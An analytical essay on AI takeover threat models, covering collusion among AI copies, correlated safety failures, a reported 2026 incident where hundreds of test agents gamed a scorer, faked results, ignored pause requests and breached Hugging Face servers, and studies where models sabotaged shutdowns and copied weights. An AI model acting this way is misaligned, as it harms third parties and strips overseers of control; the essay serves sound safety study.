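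Revolutions are hard to predict partly because people hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, and Macy and Evtushenko cite his work among the explanations for why the Iranian revolution and the Soviet collapse came as a surprise. A man who hates his government but praises it in public deceives both the police and the neighbour who would have joined him in a protest. Misaligned AI systems would have the same problem. Each would hide its goals from humans, so the others would have little evidence that it was willing to revolt. This could keep p low for years, but a few open rebels could then raise it very quickly.

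### How alike would the systems be?

Officers have to guess what other officers will do, but a copy of an AI model can predict what other copies will do by asking what it would do itself. If 100 copies see the same evidence, and know this, each can expect the other 99 to make the same decision it does. For each copy, p is then close to 1 if it revolts and close to 0 if it doesn't. Comparing 0.8 with 0.3, they might all revolt without communicating.

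Some philosophers would reject this reasoning, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the others to choose the same. The reasoning is also hard to apply in practice, because copies at work see different things. One is preparing tax returns while another runs a warehouse, and either might be in a test that its overseers designed to look like an opportunity.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, expects most advanced systems to be very similar. Training a leading model costs so much more than running a copy that most organisations will use an existing model. Those that train their own, such as governments that don't trust foreign AI, will probably imitate a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use each generation of AI to help build the next, and flaws may carry over. He concluded that advanced systems would probably be either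 all aligned or all misaligned, and that misaligned ones could easily coordinate.

One critic replied that similar algorithms needn't produce similar goals, because companies adjust the same base model for very different jobs. Hubinger thought these adjustments would mostly determine which task a general system does, without changing its underlying goals. The critic also pointed out that humans are built alike but often fail to cooperate, and that even identical systems can be rivals if each wants something for itself. I think the critic is right about this last point, since air forces with similar fighter planes still fight each other.

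 Likeness makes systems easier to predict, but whether they gain from joining forces depends on what they want.

Systems from different companies could still go wrong under the same conditions, because the companies use similar safety techniques. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. If ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

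Three of the cheapest techniques share nearly all their weaknesses. The first trains a model on human ratings of its answers, the second uses an AI to do the rating, and in the third a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail if models learn early to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Collusion between AI systems could defeat the second and third, as well as AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge. Six of the seven techniques could fail because models apply what they learned in training to new situations in dangerous ways. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, but it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

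Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is based on judgements rather than measurements. Some of these judgements are inconsistent. In their table, they mark iterated amplification, in which a human splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, as safe from collusion, but in their text they write that it may be prone to it. They also leave out monitoring and other safeguards that work even when training has failed.

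That comparison is about combining AI safety techniques, but similar arithmetic applies to several developers. Suppose three developers each have a 10% chance of building a misaligned system. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all three do so is 0.1%. If half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw they all share, the chance is about 5%, or about fifty times as high.

Shared flaws also weaken an argument in *the polarity problem* that humanity may be safer with many superintelligent systems than with one. The reasoning is that if each system has only a 10% chance of being aligned, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. The chance that at least one of twenty systems is aligned is 88% if they were developed independently, but still about 10% if they are copies of the same system. Even one aligned system might not be enough, since the argument requires a critical mass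 of them.

### What would keep them apart?

Kokotajlo thinks a few companies' models may end up deciding almost everything, and he expects AI systems to split naturally into factions by company. All copies of a company's flagship model would have the same values, and the factions would make deals with one another, much as countries sign treaties.

If the systems form only a handful of factions, defecting together would require agreement among a few parties, which is much easier than coordinating millions. It would be much harder if companies adjusted every copy so heavily that the system running a factory and the one directing traffic had different goals. Even a handful of factions would have to agree on how to divide the world afterwards, and the weaker ones would have to worry that the strongest would turn on them next.

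That worry might protect humans for a while, because a faction that helps strip humans of their property sets a precedent for doing the same to other weak groups. But history suggests this protection is unreliable. European powers in North America sometimes fought alongside Native Americans against other Europeans, and at other times formed coalitions that excluded Native Americans.

Humans could also encourage systems to inform by promising any AI that admits to being misaligned a generous amount of whatever it wants, such as a data centre of its own. This might tempt a system that needed many partners to take over the world, but not one that could do it alone. If ten systems are plotting and each independently has a 5% chance of informing, there's a 40% chance that at least one will. But ten copies of one model may all make the same choice, and then the chance is still close to 5%. Kokotajlo's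 biggest concern is whether humans would keep the promise. AI systems have no legal rights, and a frightened public might not let a misaligned one keep running in a data centre. A system that expects humans to break the promise has no reason to come forward.

The prospect of replacement gives an older model more reason to revolt, but it could also divide the systems. The successor's influence is still growing, so it would do better to wait. If the two have different goals, the successor might even gain by reporting the older model and taking over its work. If the older model has passed its goals on to the successor, as Hubinger thinks could happen, this conflict does not arise, but the older model also has less to lose from being retired.

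The systems might also profit so much from lawful trade that they never have reason to revolt. Systems with many different goals could benefit from keeping markets, contracts and courts, and humans might survive as a poor minority under the same laws. Kokotajlo gives something like this only about a 5% chance of working. Wei Dai raised a bleaker possibility, in which the systems keep the peace because they expect to end up with nearly everything anyway.

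In the payoff example, a system that gets more than 0.8 from lawful trade never revolts, however many others it expects to join. If its gains from trade fell from 0.85 to 0.75, it would revolt once it was 94% sure that enough others would too.

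## What do real failures of automated and AI systems show?

As far as anyone knows, no group of AI systems has ever tried to take control from humans, so nobody can check the theory against a real case. But automated systems have failed together by accident, and in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents joined an attack that no human had ordered.

### Failing together by accident

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. In a joint report that September, two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced this "flash crash" to a fund company that was selling futures contracts (in effect, bets on the level of share prices) worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price.

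High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and then began selling them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. An automatic rule at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, which was long enough for buyers to return.

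Shares took longer to recover. As prices fell, many other firms' programs reached their safety limits and stopped trading. This left some shares with almost no buyers, and over the next few minutes a few sold for a cent. Buyers returned once firms had checked their data and systems, and most shares were back near their earlier prices by three o'clock. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices. The futures exchange disputed that one seller had caused the crash, since the fund's contracts made up less than 9% of the volume while it was selling. Whoever started it, the same price movements triggered the other firms' limits, so their programs withdrew together without communicating. This is much like the accidental cascade in Christiano's essay. Each program did what its owner had set it to do, and none resisted when people stepped in.

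The CrowdStrike outage had a simpler cause but took much longer to repair. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows computers. Early on 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update, which it withdrew after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update had by then crashed about 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

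According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the update relied on 21 pieces of data where the software supplied only 20. A checking tool should have caught the mismatch, but it was also set up for 21. This is an ordinary software example of a problem Christiano worries about, in which AI guards have the same flaw as the systems they guard.

Many of the crashed computers couldn't download the repair, so technicians had to fix them by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% were working again after ten days, so recovery took more than a hundred times as long as the error took to spread. As with the ten power grids in the earlier example, the speed of recovery depended on how many people could restart systems by hand. This time there were enough people, and more than 99% of Windows machines had kept working.

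### How 700 agents came to attack Hugging Face

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, expected to gain something from the attack, unlike the trading programs and the security software, which had nothing to gain from failing.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. It ran the tests without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure the models' full ability.

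Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among them. The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, so its agents rarely gave up.

On 8 July one of these agents noticed that others were using the same internal software store and that it could leave messages there, so it posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By 13 July the total had reached roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigation, conducted on behalf of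 METR and Redwood Research, drew on six days at OpenAI's premises.

According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents worked out within four hours how to cheat by producing the right code for any task. They could have handed it in and passed. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the code. The agents spent the next few days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

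One agent organised much of this work. It had the same task as the agent that started the message board, but a larger budget, and it took over the first agent's notes. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Agents set up mailboxes, gave one another vetoes over shared projects and eventually signed some messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. They also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when none did.

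The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to extract private data from the company's systems. A second agent confirmed that it worked and told the rest. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved by then. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined, and newcomers brought the total to about 700.

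OpenAI said in a technical report, published the same day as the outside investigation, that agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling part of one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

### Why did they join?

Wijk and colleagues had AI systems read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Many agents had several reasons:

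| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail but concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer rather than steal answers. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's own account also told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

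Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. Another agent gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents refused to join the attack, including one that called what it saw on the board "clearly unethical". Some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed it had probably taken part in the attack itself. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so whether each one joined or refused probably depended on what it had read and done so far,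 or on chance. A copy could usually, but not always, have predicted what the others would do by considering what it would do itself.

None of the agents told a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it when they searched about 1,300 transcripts. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none of them would have done so is about one in 170,000. So either the chance for each agent was far below 1% or the agents weren't independent. This is discouraging for any plan that relies on one conspirator informing on the rest, though nobody had offered these agents a reward or an easy way to report.

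Most agents joined the attack after they learned on a shared message board that the way in worked, which suddenly made the attack more useful to all of them. Imitation and orders then brought in more agents. The jump from 20% to over 90% resembles a crowd tipping in Granovetter's threshold models, but there is little sign that the agents were waiting for safety in numbers, as his rioters do. The case shows that hundreds of agents can switch to a common plan within hours without agreeing on it beforehand. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would do so if failure meant losing everything.

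Some agents did accept large risks for the others. Organisers recruited volunteers, usually with little budget left, for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own task. One volunteer had to accept "permadeath". Another tried to put off its experiment for two hours, and a fellow agent pressed it to keep its promise because the result could save hundreds. Ngo had doubted that AI systems could hold one another to a plan, but these agents managed it to some extent by argument alone. However, many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the code too early. One reasoned that its prospects were near zero, so it would lose very little by volunteering.

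Was this a bid for lasting influence? Credentials and infrastructure are useful for almost any goal, and some agents passed on their notes as their own runs were ending. An influence-seeking system might do the same. But these agents wanted resources in order to pass a test, and the investigators found no plan for using them afterwards. (Whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances was outside the investigation's scope.)

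The incident is much closer to Christiano's other story, about systems that aim only for good reports. The agents tried to alter the records of their actions so that the scorer would see an honest solution. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could tell. The agents showed only rare and weak signs of intent to deceive people.

### What ended it?

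At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think some outside process killed the agents. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

OpenAI still hadn't noticed the attack, and it had missed several earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff followed an alert and found agents doing much the same, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the software store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests on 7 July without understanding what the board had been for.

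After 13 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own research network and eventually gained full control of one group of computers. An alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate, and it stopped the tests soon afterwards. By then, agents running a different internal model had found keys and code left over from the earlier break-in and used them to regain administrator access. This was possible whether or not the earlier agents intended it, because nobody had removed what they left behind. OpenAI stopped all use of the main model on 25 July and found one last version from the same family on 29 July, nine days after it had linked its agents to the attack.

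People could take this long because they could manage without the agents. No hospital or power grid depended on them, so OpenAI could switch them off and lose only research time. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and, as far as the reports show, couldn't keep running anywhere else. The case lacked both of Christiano's conditions for an unrecoverable failure, which are deep dependence and powerful systems that people can't get rid of.

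OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. It also found that the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure under the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company's own tests after the event, and it had tuned its monitors to the behaviour it was looking for, which a future attack may not resemble.

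The outside investigation has weaknesses too. OpenAI set its scope, which ended on 13 July and so left out the later break-in at OpenAI itself. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the investigation blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms, and wanted the investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

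### Would different models do the same?

The Hugging Face attack came close to the worst case, in which all the agents are alike. Copies of one OpenAI model made up about 95% of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, made up the other 5%. OpenAI had trained the more common model to work with other agents, and some of that training took place while an earlier message board was in use. Agents with identical tasks sought each other out. Wijk and colleagues mention that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, which suggests that the behavior isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

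The 90% figure could also mislead because it counts only agents already on the board, most of which had gone looking for a way to cheat. The 700 attackers were at most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI launched.

An economy would contain models from many developers, and two studies have measured how similar such models' mistakes are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions and on screening job applicants. On one set of questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company tended to be more alike, but the larger and more accurate models made very similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

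Random choice is a weak baseline, though. One wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, so human students would probably also agree more than 33% of the time. And if the official answer to a question is wrong, the best models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy, because two good models agree often simply by being right. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on about 81% of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, they have covered nearly half the distance between 81% and complete agreement, so their similarity is about 0.46. (The real measure uses the probability that a model gives to each option, rather than only its final choice.)

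Goel and colleagues then had AI judges grade other models' answers. One judge graded 38 models on about 8,700 questions each. The judges tended to favour models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Mistakes also became more similar as models became more capable. This supports Christiano's fear that AI guards will miss the mistakes they would make themselves. But a strong model learned more from a weaker supervisor when their knowledge differed, so choosing a guard unlike the system it guards should help.

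Neither study tested the models' goals, which matter more for a joint defection. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by researchers in California, comes closer. The researchers gave models tasks in which following instructions would lead to another AI system's shutdown. In one scenario, described by Toback (2026) in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, a fictional company told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. The models had no instructions to protect the other system and had only information about how it had behaved towards them.

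All eight models, from six developers, sometimes protected the other model anyway. They put deliberate errors in their answers, disabled the shutdown process, pretended to comply, or copied the other model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to another location. They did this even for uncooperative systems, but more often for cooperative ones, at rates of up to 99%. They also resisted their own shutdown more when another AI system was present.

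The 99% figure is the highest rate, and it comes from invented situations. The models may have learned from human stories that people save their colleagues. According to Fortune, the researchers suggested this explanation, as well as a general dislike of harming other agents and "something resembling AI solidarity". The models protected even uncooperative systems, so they don't seem to have been trading favours. These results don't show that the models formed a coalition against humans.

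But an AI guard that won't shut down another AI system is a poor guard, whatever its reasons. The most charitable explanation is that these models dislike causing harm. If so, they ought to be reluctant to join in attacks on people too. Yet many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face expressed ethical doubts, and very few stopped.

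## Can one actor gain a decisive advantage in a gradual takeoff?

A revolt by many AI systems needs each of them to expect the others to join. A single company, government or AI system that got far enough ahead could take control without waiting for anyone. Critics of the older picture thought a gradual takeoff ruled this out, because no project would out-research the rest of the world. Kokotajlo accepted their picture of the takeoff, with progress like the Industrial Revolution's but 10 to 100 times faster, and argued that their conclusion still didn't follow:

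1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a state with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could have conquered the world.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years is worth as much as 30 years was then.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, so an AI project might well have one.
4. A project can hold its lead, or even lengthen it, by keeping its discoveries private.
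5. One project may therefore become able to take over the world, even in a gradual takeoff.

Assuming a gradual takeoff, Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would gain the ability to take over at 30% or more. The estimate does not cover whether the project would use that ability. A project whose AI did what its developers wanted might not use it, or might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects. Kokotajlo was more worried about a misaligned AI inside the leading project.

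In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage), he later withdrew the argument because he found a mistake in step 4. He still defended the first two steps, though they also have problems.

### What was a 30-year lead worth?

Kokotajlo compared military power across eras using chess's Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than both Poland at the time and the entire world of 1910. He put the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below everyone else combined, which would give them roughly a 15% chance of winning. According to step 1 of his argument, there were several occasions in the past 300 years when the strongest state would have had at least a 90% chance of defeating the whole world of 30 years earlier.

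These ratings are guesses by someone who says he is not a historian, and most of his evidence is about weapons. For example, by 1860 one of the new iron-hulled steamships could have defeated all the best fleets of 1850. A modern squadron would win dogfights against planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition.

Running out of supplies is a serious problem, though. One commenter objected that 1939 Germany depended on foreign trade that didn't exist in 1910, and that its tanks would have stopped for lack of fuel. Kokotajlo answered that Germany could have seized western Europe first and used its industry. The commenter replied that 1910 Europe couldn't have produced enough fuel or steel either, and Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right.

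Better weapons don't settle wars by themselves. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that how armies use their equipment is central to who wins. *Deficiency of Disparity* gives three cases in which the weaker side won or forced a stalemate: Japan's war with Russia in 1904–05, the recent war in Afghanistan and the war in Ukraine. These cases are only partial evidence against step 1. In Afghanistan, the United States and its allies wanted a friendly government that could survive without them, which is harder to achieve than defeating an army. An AI system that didn't care what happened to the population might have an easier task.

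Industrial-era leads tended to be short. Gilli and Gilli write in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. They argue that copying has since become much harder because weapons are so complex, and that China still struggles to match American fighter jets. If advanced AI is as hard to copy as a fighter jet, a leader could stay ahead for longer than Britain did, but it could lose its lead overnight if a thief can copy the finished system as a file.

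A weakness of Step 2 is that it assumes everything relevant to conquest speeds up together. If research becomes 100 times faster but building a factory still takes two years, an actor with a lead of 0.3 years might have excellent designs but no weapons built from them. Kokotajlo's best answer, in his later work, is that software alone might be enough. Better programs for flying drones, aiming missile defences, breaking into computers and persuading people could all run on existing equipment.

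### Could a project keep its discoveries to itself?

In Kokotajlo's model, each project decides whether to publish its discoveries, and can use its own secrets plus everything others publish. Suppose the leader makes 10 discoveries a year and keeps them all secret, while the rest of the world makes 90 and publishes them. After a year, the leader can use 100 new discoveries and everyone else can use 90. A project can therefore get ahead without doing more research than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo's later correction doesn't affect this point.

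Discoveries spread through leaks, spies and sales. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little in a takeoff, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Kokotajlo noted that England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the blueprints out. He thought an AI project would keep its secrets better because one organisation leaks far less than a whole economy.

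Sales are harder to give up. Kokotajlo noted that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had never made a profit by 2019 and relied on its parent company's money, so he thought a leading project could go without income for about five years. Christiano objected in the comments that a company normally sells the use of its inventions and spends the money on developing more. A project that refused to sell would fall behind, especially in a boom. If the economy doubled every year, an investor who started with 1% of the world's wealth and earned nothing would own about 0.1% after three years. Kokotajlo accepted much of this. But a project can also sell the use of an invention without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine, and a government can raise money by taxing the boom.

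In the scenario Kokotajlo found most plausible, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early on and are funded by huge investments or government money. One company is a year ahead, but spying, sales and leaks cut its lead to six months. He equated this with a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but his own speed-up gives only 5 to 50 years. For six months to equal 30 years, progress would have to be 60 times faster. So even before accounting for the mistake he himself found, the scenario worked only towards the upper end of his range.

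Rivals could also join forces and deny the leader their discoveries. Kokotajlo replied that such coalitions would be harder to form than trade embargoes, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. This is doubtful if progress depends mainly on computing power, as Christiano thought, since countries can refuse to sell chips. Kokotajlo also said that a successful coalition would be another project with a decisive advantage. That is true by definition, but it only weakly answers the fear that a small group will overpower everyone else, because a coalition strong enough to prevent this might include most of the world. Kokotajlo did expect that only a few people would control the coalition.

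### Two cars on a ramp

The mistake was to confuse two measures of a lead. An idea lead is the number of discoveries that one project has and another lacks, while a clock-time lead is the time the other project needs to catch up. Step 2 is about clock-time leads, but the argument that secrecy lengthens a lead was about idea leads.

The *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains the difference between an idea lead and a clock-time lead with two identical cars that accelerate one after the other up a ramp onto a highway. If one car enters the ramp three seconds before the other, it stays three seconds ahead, but the distance between them grows from 30 metres at 10 metres per second to 90 metres at 30 metres per second. Similarly, if all projects kept all their discoveries secret and progressed in proportion to what they knew, the leader's idea lead would grow while its clock-time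 lead stayed the same.

Real projects also learn from published work. Suppose the leading project finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from discoveries that everyone can use. Kokotajlo compares this to a strong wind that provides 90% of the front car's acceleration and pushes both cars equally. The front car's lead in distance grows slightly, perhaps from 30 metres to 33. But at 30 metres per second, the car behind covers 33 metres in 1.1 seconds, so the lead in time shrinks from three seconds to 1.1.

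The correction greatly weakens the argument. For a project that produces only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout the takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been during the twentieth century. Other advantages might help a leader, which attracts talent and investment, collects more data from its users and can lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Kokotajlo thought these advantages would have to be very strong to make up the difference. In the comments he wrote that the corrected argument came close to supporting the opposite conclusion, because a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely research is spread.

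### The same mistake in numbers

A hypothetical example illustrates the mistake. Suppose the world makes 100 discoveries a year. A 30-year lead would then require 3,000 discoveries that nobody else has, and an actor with 100 secret discoveries would be only one year ahead.

Research then becomes ten times faster, and the world makes 1,000 discoveries a year. According to step 2, a three-year lead is enough, but the world still makes 3,000 discoveries in that time. The actor's 100 secrets are worth only 0.1 years, so its lead is still 30 times too small, because the speed-up cut both the lead it needs and the lead it has by a factor of ten.

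Faster research therefore helps the leader only if its stock of secrets grows too. Sammy Martin, who has also written about AI takeover scenarios, suggested in the comments that it might, because leaks, theft and spying depend on people and institutions, which may not speed up nearly as much as research does. If a rival's spy always takes a year to steal a secret, the leader collects far more secrets in that year when research is fast.

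Suppose, then, that every secret lasts exactly one year. The actor's hoard equals its share of the world's research, times the number of discoveries the world makes in a year:

| Pace of research | World's discoveries per year | Hoard with a 10% share | Hoard with a 30% share | Hoard needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 10 | 30 | 3,000 |
| 10 times faster | 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 100 times faster | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

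An actor would gain a decisive advantage only if it did 30% of the research and research ran at 100 times the normal pace. At that pace, an actor doing 10% of the research would have to keep each secret for three years to gain the same advantage.

This is the most favourable version of the argument, because it assumes that no rival has a similar stock of secret discoveries. If a second company does 20% of the research and also keeps its results secret, it has 2,000 discoveries. If the leader has made all of those discoveries too, its lead shrinks to 1,000. If none of them overlap, the second company has 2,000 discoveries that the leader lacks. The table also assumes that every discovery is equally useful, that the actor can put each one to use at once, and that 3,000 would still be enough for a decisive advantage in a world full of AI.

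The assumption about how long secrets last is probably the weakest. Rivals can make the same discoveries themselves, and they do so faster as research speeds up, even if spies still work at human speed. At 100 times the normal pace, the rest of the world makes 7,000 discoveries a year even if the leader makes 30% of the total. If rivals rediscovered each secret after a month, the leader would hold only 250 secrets at a time.

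Kokotajlo agreed with Martin that slower leaks would matter, but was unsure whether they could outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads. He predicted only that a decisive advantage is probably more likely this time than in past accelerations. A more recent commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks would become much rarer once AI does all the research, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the team. This assumes that the AIs doing the research don't pass secrets on.

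If the favourable assumptions did hold, an actor could gain a decisive advantage without any sudden jump in the pace of research. Suppose the pace doubles every year and the actor has a steady 30% share. A year before the pace reaches 100 times normal, the actor has roughly half the discoveries it needs. Everyone can see research speeding up, but only the actor knows how many discoveries it has kept secret, so others may not know they have a year left before it gains the advantage. This example doesn't address how large the leads between developers are today, or whether AI that improves AI research could widen them.

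### Countries and companies

Kokotajlo still thought that a takeoff could last several years and be very unevenly spread. He thought a corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start could probably gain a decisive advantage. The table supports this only at the fastest pace, and only if the corporation's rivals can't keep comparable secrets.

Countries are in a better position than companies to gain a decisive advantage. Christiano, whose view Kokotajlo had set out to challenge, disagreed with him about companies but agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead". He added that such a power might eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to happen over shorter and shorter periods if progress accelerated.

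Size explains much of the difference. Another commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo took his 30-year figure from the largest countries, then applied it to AI projects that spent perhaps a billion dollars a year, about 1/100,000 of the world economy. A large country may need to double its power only three times to overtake everyone else, while such a project needs about 17 doublings just to reach the world's present size, and the rest of the world would be growing in the meantime.

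Even a large country would struggle to outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries cooperated. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) considers a period in which growth keeps getting faster. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level ability.) Countries that all grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the largest economy can pull further and further ahead. Even then, if the United States starts with 25% of world output and all countries get the new technology at the same time, the others could trade among themselves as a bloc with 75% and outgrow it.

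Davidson nevertheless concludes that the country leading in AI could outgrow the rest of the world if it tried hard to. Forethought, the research organisation that published the analysis, says a single company is less likely to do this but calls it "strikingly plausible". A country that outgrew the world might still be unable to conquer it, since a smaller country with nuclear weapons could deter an attack. A lead in military technology might also matter long before any country produced half the world's output.

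### When a small actor captures a large one

Kokotajlo replied to the problem of size by arguing that small actors often take over large ones. He imagined a corporation taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", with help from advanced technology, rather than by fighting it. He usually also imagined that AI systems had already taken over the corporation. In the example above, an actor with 2% of the world's research might gain control of a state with 30%, without making any more discoveries itself.

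AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* gives his historical evidence, which comes from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and ruled the capital through him for a time. After a rebellion drove the Spaniards out, he returned with an army of native allies and captured the city in 1521. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, kidnapped its emperor and gave orders through him. By 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque had carried out a Portuguese plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

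Kokotajlo attributed the conquistadors' success partly to technology that was better than their opponents', though not overwhelmingly so, and otherwise to experience and cunning. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. If that's right, comparing a conqueror's initial strength with the whole world's is misleading, because the conqueror only has to be strong enough to win the next battle.

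Historians give this reading mixed support. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), the historian Camilla Townsend treats technology as central to the conquest of Mexico. In her account, the Spanish had a large advantage that included ships, navigation tools, horses, steel and printing presses as well as guns. She argues that the Aztecs noticed the gap at once and responded intelligently, and she finds little evidence that they mistook the Spaniards for gods. If she is right, Cortés is a poor example of someone winning with only a small lead.

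Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* gives native people a much larger part in the conquest. The Spaniards' native allies vastly outnumbered them, and Publishers Weekly's review summarises it as in many respects a civil war between natives. This fits Kokotajlo's idea that conquerors grow by gaining allies. But according to the Native American news outlet ICT, Restall also rejects the story that the Aztecs lost to superior communication and cunning. He blames disease, political rivalries in the Valley of Mexico and Spanish steel.

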